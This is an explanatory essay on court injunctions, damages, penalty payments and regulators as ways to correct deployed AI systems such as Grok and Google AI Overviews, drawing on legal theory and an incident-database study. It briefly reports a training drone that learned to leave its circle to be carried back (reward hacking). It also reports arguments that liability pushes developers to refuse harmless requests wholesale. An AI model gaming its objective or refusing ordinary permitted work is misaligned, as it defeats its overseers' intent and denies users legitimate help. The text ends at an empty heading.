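# Injunctions and private litigation as tools for correcting deployed AI models

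## What a court can order, and which parts of an AI product can be changed

On 26 March 2026, the Amsterdam District Court ordered the American company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from making non-consensual sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands. xAI must pay €100,000 for each day it fails to comply, up to €10 million.

An injunction is a court order that tells a party to do something or to stop doing it. Courts have long used injunctions against polluting factories, newspapers and sellers of copied goods, but they are harder to apply to AI models. A newspaper that loses a libel case can delete the sentence, whereas a chatbot usually has no stored sentence to delete. It generates each answer from numerical weights set during training, so a company that wants to stop one kind of answer has to change part of the system that produces it, and the change has to work for requests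 nobody has typed yet. A behavioural fix is a specific change in what a deployed AI system outputs or does, which excludes paying money or withdrawing the whole product. Claimants can seek such a fix through several legal routes, and engineers can make it in several parts of the system.

### The legal tools

A court issues a preliminary injunction quickly, on provisional evidence, before it has decided the case. It issues a final injunction with its judgment on the merits, after both sides have presented their proof. A full case can take years and companies replace their models every few months, so preliminary injunctions matter a great deal in disputes over AI.

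In the United States, a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm will follow without it, meaning harm that money cannot later make good. The judge also considers each side's chance of winning at trial and the private and public interests at stake, according to the comparison with German law in TransLegal's legal dictionary entry *Einstweilige Verfügung*. Federal courts normally require the claimant to post security as well, in case the order turns out to be wrong. A claimant who wins the case may still receive only money, because the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in eBay v. MercExchange allows a final injunction only if the claimant also shows that the injury is irreparable, that damages are inadequate, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that an order would not harm the public interest.

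Under sections 1004 and 823 of the German Civil Code, a person can demand that someone stop infringing a protected right if there is a risk of repetition. In May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) applied those sections to false statements about two publishers in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that accompany search results. Google replied that the contested summaries no longer appeared. The court still found a risk of repetition, because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements reappeared and, by its own account, nobody could reliably rule out that its algorithms would produce them again.

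To get an interim order from a German court, a claimant must make both the claim and its urgency credible. The European e-Justice Portal's *Securing assets during a claim in EU countries* lists an affidavit as one way to do this. The portal describes a hearing as the general rule, with an exception for urgent cases. Pfitzner, von Schlabrendorff and Hecht (2026), in the practitioners' guide *Litigation 2026*, call decisions without a hearing common practice. A company that expects an application against it can file a protective brief beforehand, and the court will then consider its arguments even if it holds no hearing. Under section 945 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a claimant whose interim order proves unfounded from the outset must compensate the other side. In the main action, the claimant needs full proof but does not have to show urgency.

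In Dutch summary proceedings, the *kort geding*, the judge may grant immediate measures if the matter is urgent and the parties' interests make such measures appropriate (article 254, Dutch *Code of Civil Procedure*, translated by Burrough, Machon and colleagues, 2025). The judge must refuse if the matter is unsuitable for quick treatment, and a decision in summary proceedings does not prejudice the main action. In intellectual-property cases, judges typically assume urgency while systematic infringement continues, but in most cases a claimant who waits more than six months can no longer rely on it, according to CMS's *Expert Guide on Preliminary Injunctions in IP in Netherlands*. For a final order, the starting point is article 3:296 of the Civil Code, under which a court orders a person who owes another a duty to perform it, unless the law or the nature of the duty dictates otherwise.

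A claimant can ask a court to order a company to stop doing something or to take a specific action, and this choice can decide the case. German courts frequently grant preliminary orders to refrain but reserve preliminary orders to act for extraordinary cases, according to a guide by the law firm Willkie. A claimant in Munich is therefore better off asking the court to stop Google from displaying a statement than to make it install a particular safeguard. Dutch judges grant both kinds of order in summary proceedings and can attach a penalty to either if the claimant asks for one, according to the guide *Preliminary injunctions in The Netherlands*. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court for an order to act, which would compel xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, July 2026).

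Sanctions for disobeying a court order also differ by country. The Dutch *dwangsom*, like the French *astreinte*, is a periodic penalty payment that a party owes for each day or each breach until it obeys. The judge sets the amount in advance, and the money goes to the claimant. The Amsterdam order imposes a daily penalty, so xAI owes the same for one forbidden image as for ten thousand on the same day, and the total reaches its cap after a hundred days of disobedience.

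In Germany, penalties do not accrue automatically. The claimant goes back to court, which can set a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, payable to the state, under section 890 of the Code of Civil Procedure. The court can also impose detention of up to six months, with a limit of two years in total, which in Google's case would fall on members of the management. Section 890 covers orders to refrain from doing something. Section 888 covers orders to do something that only the defendant can do, and WIPO's *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges* gives the maximum financial penalty under that section as €25,000 per violation. Common-law courts, such as those of the United States and England, treat disobedience of an order as contempt, which a judge can punish with fines and, in serious cases, prison. The order itself usually does not specify the amount of the fine.

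A tort suit is a civil claim by someone who says that another's wrongful conduct harmed them. It usually seeks damages, which is money for harm already done. A damages award does not require the company to change its product, though the company may do so to avoid another claim. A court can also order a change without holding the company liable for the harm. xAI and its co-defendants argued before the Rechtbank Amsterdam that users make the images and Grok is only their instrument. The court held that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is itself liable for them.

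Many suits end earlier, in a settlement. A settlement is a contract in which the company can promise conduct, such as an age check or a yearly audit, as well as money. Breaking the promise is ordinarily a breach of contract. If a judge has entered the terms as a court order, which American lawyers call a consent decree, the court can also hold the company in contempt for breaking them. The undertaking that the Munich publishers demanded from Google before they sued is similar, since it is a private promise not to repeat a statement, with a penalty attached.

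An injured person does not always have to sue personally. Under article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code, a foundation or association can bring a collective action to protect the similar interests of other people, if its statutes commit it to those interests and it safeguards them sufficiently. The organisation must first try to settle the matter by consultation. Offlimits, the Dutch centre against online abuse that sued xAI, asked for no damages and pursued an idealistic aim, so the court applied a lighter version of the requirements and did not require it to name the people it represented. In an American class action, one or more members of the affected group sue on behalf of the rest.

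### How a regulator's order differs

A regulator is a public authority that can investigate, order or fine under a statute without first winning a private lawsuit. It chooses its own cases, so a person who suffers harm can complain to it but cannot make it act. In the Google case, the Munich judges observed that the EU's AI Act, so far as it was in force, gave the publishers only a right to complain to the market surveillance authority. The Act leaves ordinary civil claims untouched, so the publishers could rely on the Civil Code. Offlimits went to court because it concluded that regulators were moving too slowly for the pace of the harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026). The European Commission had opened an investigation of X, the social network that carries Grok, on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act,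 the EU's law on online platforms.

In a lawsuit the parties gather the facts. Offlimits typed requests into Grok and filed screenshots of the results, and the companies' lawyers asked for the account, the exact wording and the dates so that they could investigate. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can demand internal information and inspect premises, so it is not limited to what an outsider can see on a screen. A regulator can also keep its own case open to supervise compliance, while in a lawsuit that work falls to the party that won the order. The Amsterdam order requires xAI to confirm in writing to Offlimits that it has complied and how, but the foundation must use its own staff and money to detect a breach and collect the penalty.

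A court order also binds only the parties it names. Legislation can cover a whole industry at once, as the EU ban on AI "nudification" tools did when it took effect in the first week of December 2026. But Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more rules or needs to enforce the ones it has.

Government orders can also come with less explanation than a court judgment. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

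### Where a deployed system can be changed

A chatbot is a trained model surrounded by a lot of ordinary software. Some changes affect only that software, while others alter the model. A company can intervene in eight places, listed here from the surface down.

Access rules determine who may use a product or feature. Around 9 January 2026, Grok's image generation became available only to paying users. An age limit, such as refusing a companion chatbot to anyone under eighteen, is also an access rule.

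Product features are the buttons and connections through which people reach the model. X offered an "edit image with Grok" option on pictures its users came across, and it could remove that option without changing Grok.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. The company could add a line telling the model not to discuss a particular private person's criminal record.

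An output filter is software outside the model that blocks or replaces a forbidden request or answer. Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers, small programs that sorted requests by subject and sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. xAI's lawyers described filters that reject certain classes of request before Grok responds.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model itself, adjusting its weights to alter how it tends to respond. For example, engineers might train an image model on thousands of requests to undress somebody, each paired with a refusal, until it usually refuses such requests.

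Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For example, a publisher might want the text of one novel removed from a model without making the model worse at English.

Retraining means building the model again from the start on different data. If the dispute concerns a collection of photographs, the company deletes the collection from the training set and trains a new model on what remains.

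When the June directive arrived, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after making a behavioural fix by training a new classifier to filter for the bypass that the government had pointed to.

Judges do not necessarily specify which part of the product must change. The Amsterdam ban on undressing images specifies a result and lets xAI decide how to achieve it, though a companion order applies to a product feature by barring X from offering Grok on its platform while Grok breaks the ban. Specifying only the result spares the judge a technical choice that he or she is poorly placed to make, and it lets the company choose the cheapest change that seems likely to satisfy the court.

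### Six tests for a fix

Whether a court issued an order, whether the product changed, and whether the order caused the change are three separate questions. xAI and X announced restrictions on Grok's images in January 2026, two months before the Amsterdam judgment, so the judgment cannot have caused those restrictions, though it may have caused later changes. Six tests can be used to compare the different routes to a fix.

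- Speed is the time from the first complaint to the changed behaviour. The date of the judgment can mislead here. The Munich publishers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 and won on 28 May, by which time the contested summaries had already stopped appearing.
- Precision is how closely the change matches what the order forbids. One measure is the residual rate, the share of relevant requests that still produce the forbidden output after a fix. The wording of the order matters as well: the Munich judges listed particular statements about particular firms, and a ban on "misleading summaries" would have given engineers much less to aim at.
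- Durability is whether the fix survives rewording by users, updates to the product and the arrival of the next model. Google's summaries varied from one search to another even without any deliberate change, so the absence of a statement today is weak evidence about next month.
- Reach is how many people besides the claimant benefit. The Munich order protects two publishers. The Amsterdam order protects everyone who lives in the Netherlands, and Offlimits (2026) argues that it works worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives. That is the winning side's reading, and it rests on a technical limit of Grok's more than on the words of the ban.
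- Side effects are what lawful users lose. The June directive concerned foreign nationals, yet Americans lost Fable 5 too.
- Checkability is whether anyone outside the company can establish that it has complied. An outsider can type requests and count the forbidden answers, but cannot see the filters, the training data or the weights. Written confirmation of the kind that xAI owes Offlimits supplies the company's own account of those hidden parts, and somebody still has to test the product.

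## What legal and economic theory predicts about courts, damages and regulators

Economists who study law usually start by assuming that a company compares the cost of a fix with what it stands to lose by leaving the product alone. Real companies also miscalculate, and some care about doing right, but the assumption is still useful because it gives definite predictions about when a lawsuit should change a product, which can be tested against actual cases.

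### Who knows, who pays and who sues

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of getting people to take care. Under liability, an injured person sues after the event, and the prospect of paying damages encourages others to be careful. Safety regulation applies beforehand, whether or not anybody gets hurt. The paper, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, gives four considerations for choosing between them: how much the authorities know about the risk compared with private parties, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape a suit, and what each system costs to administer.

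Liability works better than regulation where a company understands the risk better than the authorities do, because a regulator who knows too little may demand the wrong amount of care. A chatbot's developer holds the weights and test results and knows what a filter would cost, which seems to favour liability. But the developer has to look for the ways its model fails, and a record of known faults is useful to the next person who sues. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability therefore discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. This matters more in AI than elsewhere because society relies on developers to discover what their models can do. Complainants supply some of the missing knowledge. For example, a publisher can see at once that a summary of its business is false, while Google or a regulator would have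 to check.

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. This matters little in most disputes over particular outputs, because one false statement will not bankrupt a large AI company. The problem is serious for a small firm that adapts a freely available model, and for any firm if the harm is large enough. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Any award would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, so it has no financial reason to prevent even greater harm.

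Companies can most easily avoid being sued when they harm many people slightly. Suppose a chatbot's error costs 10,000 people €500 each. Few of them would hire a lawyer over €500, and some would never learn that a chatbot had caused their loss. If one in a hundred sues, the company expects to pay €50,000 for €5 million of harm, so it would refuse to spend €60,000 on a fix. A collective action would bring the expected payment closer to the harm.

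Courts spend nothing on a product until somebody complains, while a regulator also has to check products that never hurt anyone. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) treats this lower administrative cost as a basic advantage of negligence, the rule under which an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Lawsuits over AI may use up much of the saving, because claimants need experts to explain the evidence. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the independent testing organisations, and that these organisations depend on the companies for access to their models.

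Shavell concluded that liability is appropriate for the typical tort, and that the state should regulate significant hazards to health or the environment directly. A deployed model can cause both kinds of harm, since the same chatbot might libel a shopkeeper and help somebody make a poison. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that using both is generally better.

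An injunction, like a regulation, requires particular conduct before further harm occurs. But it depends, as a damages claim does, on an injured person who knows what went wrong and decides to sue.

### Protecting a right with an order or with a price

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, separate who holds a right from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take the right must first buy it at a price the holder accepts. A liability rule lets others take or destroy the right if they pay its value, as set by a court or another public body. For example, a polluting factory needs its neighbour's consent to continue if the neighbour can get an injunction, but it may go on polluting and pay if the neighbour can get only damages.

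Property rules work badly when a buyer has to bargain with many people. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a park that would be worth $10 million to a town, on land that its thousand owners value at $8 million in total. Everyone could gain from a sale, but each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, and if enough of them do, the sale fails. The problem is worse for accidents, because drivers cannot negotiate beforehand with everyone they might hit.

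A chatbot company is in much the same position as the driver. Users can type in any name, and the company cannot buy permission from everyone a wrong answer might be about. Damages therefore look like the better protection against scattered mistakes that money can repair, since the only sure way to prevent all of them is to withdraw the product. An injunction becomes more attractive once a particular person has complained about a particular answer, because the company then knows whose right is at stake and may be able to block the answer cheaply.

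The claimant's bargaining power depends on how much the company would have to spend to comply with the injunction. If a €20,000 filter would satisfy the order, the company will not pay the claimant more than €20,000 to give it up. If only a €50 million retraining would satisfy it, the owner of one photograph could hold out for a large part of that sum, even if a licence for the picture would have cost €500. An American court can avoid that result by refusing the injunction under the *eBay* test and awarding damages instead.

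Calabresi and Melamed also discuss inalienable rights, which the holder may not sell even to a willing buyer. They see a case for a flat ban where an activity harms so many people that nobody would pay the full price of continuing it, because calculating that price would be wasted effort. They also see one where no court could put an acceptable figure on the harm. Sexual images of real people made without their consent appear to meet both conditions, and for images of children no consent could make the product acceptable. The theory therefore favours banning such images over making the company pay for each one.

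### Ordering a system that learns

An injunction achieves little if the company cannot make its product comply. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) opens with engineers training a drone to stay inside a circle and fly towards its centre. Whenever the drone left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned to leave the circle when it was near the edge, because being carried back was the best way to reach the centre.

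Judges, like those engineers, can describe what they want too loosely. People read sensible exceptions into an order. A court that forbids a landowner to cut timber, for example, will not punish the owner for felling a rotten tree about to fall on the neighbour's house. With a machine, somebody has to think of the exceptions in advance and write them down.

An order against a robot is in practice an order to a person to change its software, and Lemley and Casey doubt that the person can always do so. A business that bought the system may have neither the skill nor the right to alter it. Even the developer may not know how to make a system unlearn something. If a court bars a program that predicts reoffending from using race, the program may instead rely on a proxy such as the street where somebody grew up. An order to ignore sex can harm women, because the program then groups them with men,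 who reoffend more often.

A flat prohibition also, in effect, requires a system to avoid the forbidden result no matter what else is lost. Lemley and Casey give the example of a self-driving car that avoids surface streets because it must never hit a pedestrian. Similarly, a chatbot that must never say anything false about a real person might refuse to discuss real people.

In "Remedies for Robots," Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey advise courts to order a result, leave the method to the company, and allow time for testing, because rushed code is often bad. The order still has to be specific, since American courts may not simply tell a defendant to obey the law. One of their examples would require a car to stop if the likelihood that a pedestrian is about to enter the intersection exceeds 0.2 percent. They note that American judges who tried to reform prisons and school districts ended up issuing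 more and more detailed orders and appointing special masters to supervise them. They think courts may not want to repeat that history with algorithms. Software is easier to correct than a prison in one respect, because a company can often send a correction to every copy already in use.

Lemley and Casey, writing before chatbots came into general use, assumed that a robot would obey a court order once somebody had translated it into code. But a language model trained to refuse a request will usually refuse, not always. If users try to get a forbidden image a million times a day and the model fails to refuse 1 in 10,000 attempts, it still produces a hundred images a day. A judge could write a maximum failure rate into the order, but each of those images may wrong somebody, and a court would probably be unwilling to tell that person that the company had complied. Under an absolute ban, a company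 would remain in breach every day even after making a very good fix.

Lemley and Casey would rarely shut the system down, even though that would end the argument about rates, because it would also destroy whatever the system does well. A shutdown may not work for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own across several companies' computers. Perez warns that many actors share control of such systems, so stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

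### Whether the threat of damages improves the product

An award of damages leads a company to change its product only if the company expects to pay again. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, makes the most ambitious proposal for raising that expectation. No court could collect compensation after a true catastrophe, so Weil proposes that courts collect some of it earlier, as punitive damages in smaller cases.

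Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of an accident the company can pay for, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe that it cannot pay for. The catastrophe adds $10 million to the expected harm. A court could make the company take that into account by adding $1 billion to the damages if the smaller accident happens, because a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion also comes to $10 million.

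In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that state courts can already award such damages without proof of malice or recklessness, but accepts that estimating a catastrophe that never happened is very hard. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also concedes that companies might prevent the small accidents and leave the large danger in place, and would tie the punitive sum to how closely the two risks are correlated. Lemley and Casey are wary of punitive damages for robots, because a machine that weighs costs accurately will decide badly if courts inflate those costs. That objection is weaker against Weil's proposal, which aims to make companies pay for a real risk that ordinary damages miss.

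According to Harvard's notice (2026) of a talk in February, Weil also wants strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence. Under strict liability, a company with less than $1 trillion in assets loses everything whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $5 trillion, so it has no reason to choose the safer of two releases. Under negligence, extra precautions improve its chance of escaping liability. Weil objects that some failures come from behaviour that nobody can yet predict or prevent, so a court could not identify a precaution the company should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model at all can be careless. This seems right for a model with known dangers, though juries would have to judge a release decision on which experts disagree.

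Many scholars doubt that a claimant could prove carelessness. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this doubt to the opacity of AI decisions, and Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, say the "black-box" problem has led some writers to give up on proving carelessness altogether. Ramakrishnan sees the main obstacle as expense rather than impossibility, and would let a jury infer carelessness from the behaviour itself if, for example, a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that companies would then insure many people who already have health insurance, and that customers would pay for the duplicate cover.

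Damages may also produce the wrong fix. Suppose a user asks for code that is usually harmless but that a criminal could misuse. Ramakrishnan observes that a developer who must pay for every misuse has a strong incentive to refuse everyone. The developer pays for the rare crime but receives only part of the benefit to honest users, so a general subsidy for AI would not remove that incentive.

In September 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the United States should regulate AI by building on tort law. By 2026 he had concluded that dangerous capabilities were emerging and that the country urgently needed regulation that applies before harm occurs. Besides the effect on disclosure, he worries that a company that has already caused more harm than it can pay for has little left to lose. It may take even greater risks before the court rules, in the hope of earning enough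 to survive.

### What a daily penalty is worth

Periodic penalty payments are easier to analyse, because the judge announces the price. Let P be the daily penalty, K the cap, T the number of days of breach, and q the probability that the claimant proves the breach, which can be difficult with a chatbot. The defendant's expected penalty is

q × min(P × T, K)

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The Amsterdam order against xAI supplies real figures for P and K, €100,000 and €10 million. The probabilities below are assumptions.

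| Days of breach | Penalty if proved | Expected penalty, q = 0.3 | Expected penalty, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €1 million | €0.3 million | €0.8 million |
| 50 | €5 million | €1.5 million | €4 million |
| 100 | €10 million | €3 million | €8 million |
| 365 | €10 million | €3 million | €8 million |

The penalty stops growing after day 100. At q = 0.3, the expected penalty never exceeds €3 million, so a company that considered only this penalty would reject any fix costing more. A €5 million fix becomes worthwhile only if the chance of proof exceeds one half, and a fix costing more than €10 million isn't worthwhile even if proof is certain.

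Many fixes also have a running cost, such as subscriptions lost when a feature disappears. Suppose a fix costs €1 million to build and €10,000 a day afterwards, with q still at 0.3. Over 50 days, obeying and disobeying both cost €1.5 million. Over 100 days, obeying is cheaper by €1 million. Over 200 days, both cost €3 million, and after that disobeying is cheaper. A capped penalty is therefore poorly suited to a permanent ban, unless the claimant can return to court for a new penalty.

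The formula applies if the claimant proves either the whole period of breach or none of it. If the claimant has a separate 30 percent chance of proving a breach on each day, the expected total keeps rising after day 100 and comes close to the full €10 million within a year. Regular testing is therefore more useful to a claimant than one large test. A partial fix also helps the defendant somewhat, because it makes forbidden images harder to find, although it does not reduce the penalty for a day on which one appears.

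In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a capped penalty can turn an injunction into something close to a liability rule, because the company can pay a known price to continue the prohibited conduct. Lemley and Casey think it unlikely that a company would treat contempt as just another business cost, and expect courts would be unhappy if one did. Contempt fines are also harder to budget for than a penalty announced in advance. Regulators can also set penalties too low. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's 2025 frontier AI law caps financial penalties at $1 million.

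Ramakrishnan cites research finding that reputational damage deterred companies more than the money they stood to lose in court. That research dates from 1983 and 1993 and concerns corporate offenders and fraud, so it is only indirect evidence about AI companies, whose customers may not mind a fault that harms someone else.

Losing a market can be a much larger threat than a penalty. If a fix costs €8 million and the expected penalty is €3 million, a 1 percent chance of losing business worth €500 million adds an expected loss of €5 million, which makes up the difference. In June 2026, the US government issued a directive against Anthropic three days after the public release of Fable 5. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the model down. That month, OpenAI also delayed a model at the government's request, under protest, although the request rested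 on voluntary agreements. Such threats work quickly, but they tend to stop the whole product and not just the faulty behaviour.

### Predictions that the evidence can test

If Shavell is right about who avoids being sued, lawsuits should be most common where one person has suffered a grave loss and knows the cause. Records of AI incidents should then include many harmful systems that no court has dealt with. Regulators should do best where a fault harms many people slightly or where the company holds the evidence.

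Theory predicts that companies will choose the cheapest change that might satisfy a judge, usually a filter, an access limit or the removal of a feature. They will often make it before judgment, while it still costs less than continuing to litigate. Court orders should rarely lead to retraining. Orders about one identifiable answer should produce precise fixes, whereas after a broad order the model is likely either to keep giving prohibited answers at a noticeable rate or to refuse lawful requests. Damages suits should lead to general precautions, such as age limits, more often than to changes in one kind of answer.

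The penalty formula predicts that a company will disobey whenever a fix costs more than the expected penalty. If a company facing the Amsterdam terms and a 30 percent chance that disobedience will be proved spends €6 million on a fix, the penalty can explain at most half of that spending. Ramakrishnan's argument about disclosure also leads to a testable prediction, that companies will publish less about their models' failures as the number of damages suits grows.

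## What incident records show about who stops harmful AI systems

If Shavell is right that many injurers are never sued, we would expect most harmful AI systems never to reach a court. We can check this against the work of Perez, who examined about 1,400 reported incidents to see what, if anything, stopped the system.

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that has collected reports since 2020. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains it. An event qualifies if an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment, and the event would not have happened without the system. Deepfakes and false statements by chatbots make up much of the catalogue, but it also covers the flight-control software behind two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

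### What counts as a stop

Perez used the database as of May 2026, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, and set aside 80 to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400, using the database's summary of each incident and up to eight reports about it. Perez resolved their disagreements and then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

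For all 1,400 incidents, the models had also recorded what, if anything, stopped the system. A stop had to interrupt the deployment while the harm was still happening. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez records no stop because the collision was already over. Apologies, internal reviews, later patches and lawsuits do not count either.

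A stop is therefore different from a behavioural fix. Microsoft stopped its chatbot Tay in 2016 by taking it offline within a day of its first racist posts, but this corrected nothing in the model. If a company instead leaves a chatbot running and installs a filter two weeks after a complaint, the filter may be exactly what the complainant wanted, but under Perez's rules it is a later patch and the incident is recorded as "no stop".

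### What halted the 241 systems

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| Private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 6.3% |
| Administrative or executive order | 58 | 4.8% |
| Court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| Cut-off by a platform or infrastructure provider | 34 | 2.8% |
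| Technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |

Private decisions account for more stops than any other single category, although agencies and courts together ordered 99, or 41 percent. Automatic "kill switches", a common topic in writing on AI safety, account for the fewest.

Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, meaning administrative, constitutional, criminal or human-rights grounds. In 2022, for instance, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. The other 13 rested on private law, such as contract or tort. Perez's example is a 2020 Italian ruling that Deliveroo's algorithm for ranking delivery riders discriminated unlawfully and had to change. That ruling came close to ordering a behavioural fix, because it concerned how the algorithm treated riders and left the delivery service running.

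Systems that acted more independently were stopped more often. The share stopped was 18 percent for simple tools, 23 percent for systems that assist a human decision, and 32 percent for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Perez could not tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

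### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 cases, a way to stop the system was available, but nobody used it. In the other 632, stopping the system was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing. The study classed no incident as impossible to stop even in principle.

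Legal authority was missing in 506 of those 632 cases, and technology in the other 126. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, illustrates the legal gap. American courts used it in bail and sentencing decisions for years after critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Switching it off would have been easy, but the courts that heard challenges did not halt it, and no other institution was set up to do so.

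If most gaps are of this kind, injunctions could help in many cases, because they supply authority. The pattern reverses for physical harm, however. The missing element was legal in 92 percent of cases of economic harm, 90 percent of societal harm and 83 percent of informational harm, but in only 20 percent of cases of physical harm. It was legal in 87 percent of cases involving non-agentic tools and 14 percent of those involving agentic systems. Perez did not preregister this breakdown and reports it as exploratory.

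Cars and robots account for about half of the 51 technical gaps in physical harm. Another 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. A judge with all the necessary authority in such a case might still be unable to order a safeguard that reliably works.

The figure of 506 depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes. Perez coded harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main things missing are a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. But Perez also acknowledged that nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand, which sounds like a technical gap. This convention settled disagreements between the models in 78 cases, and Perez found that recoding those cases as technical would lower the legal share from 80 to 68 percent.

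That test is too mild. A word search of both models' explanations found that they also gave the convention as a reason in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 were counted as technical, only 257 of the 632 gaps, or 41 percent, would be legal. Whether law or technology is the main obstacle therefore depends largely on a judgment about deepfakes, and Grok's undressing images require the same judgment.

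### How reliable the counts are

Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models agreed on the initial screening in 91 percent of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80 percent, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 percent. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The three results were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. The kappa for stops is well below the 80 percent raw agreement because "nothing" is nearly always the right answer, so even two careless coders would often agree. The formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 63 percent agreement.

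Perez resolved the disagreements by personally deciding hard cases, then applying six fixed rules, and finally using a default that favoured finding a stop. Reversing the default would raise the no-stop rate from 80 to about 86 percent. The no-stop rate was 82.6 percent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically without Perez's intervention. The finding that stops are rare in this database is therefore robust. The feasibility findings are weaker, and Perez has no agreement figure for the choice between a legal and a technical gap.

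Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five. A few such errors would barely affect a group of 972 but could greatly affect a group of 13.

The database is a skewed sample because it depends on what becomes public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that it draws its incidents from news articles. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a study of reported responses to 9,705 incident entries in three databases, explains that lawsuits and regulatory orders are often public, while companies usually keep retraining, fine-tuning and changes to monitoring in internal records. News-based data will therefore tend to overstate the role of courts relative to companies' own engineers.

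### What thirteen private-law orders can show

Private-law orders stopped the system in about one in 93 reported incidents, so they can work but are rare in the record. This figure does not measure how often claimants who ask for an injunction get one, because Perez did not count the requests. The success rate would be high if the thirteen orders came from 20 applications, but low if they came from 500.

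The number also leaves out cases where the threat of a lawsuit was enough to make a company act. A company that withdrew a chatbot after receiving a lawyer's letter would be counted among the 76 private decisions. Theory predicts that companies will often give way before judgment, so some of litigation's effect may be in that row of the table, and some may be in later patches, which the study does not count. Lawsuits are also slow, and half the incidents date from 2024 or later, so courts may not yet have decided many of the resulting cases.

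Regulators stopped 58 systems, but that count is also weak evidence that they are more than four times as effective, because some of those systems were aircraft and driverless cars, which need official permission to operate in the first place. When California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, it used a power that no regulator has over most chatbots. The split between public and private law among the 41 court orders is uncertain too. Even if the orders were a random sample, which they are not, the private-law share could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 47 percent.

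### Counting changes to the product

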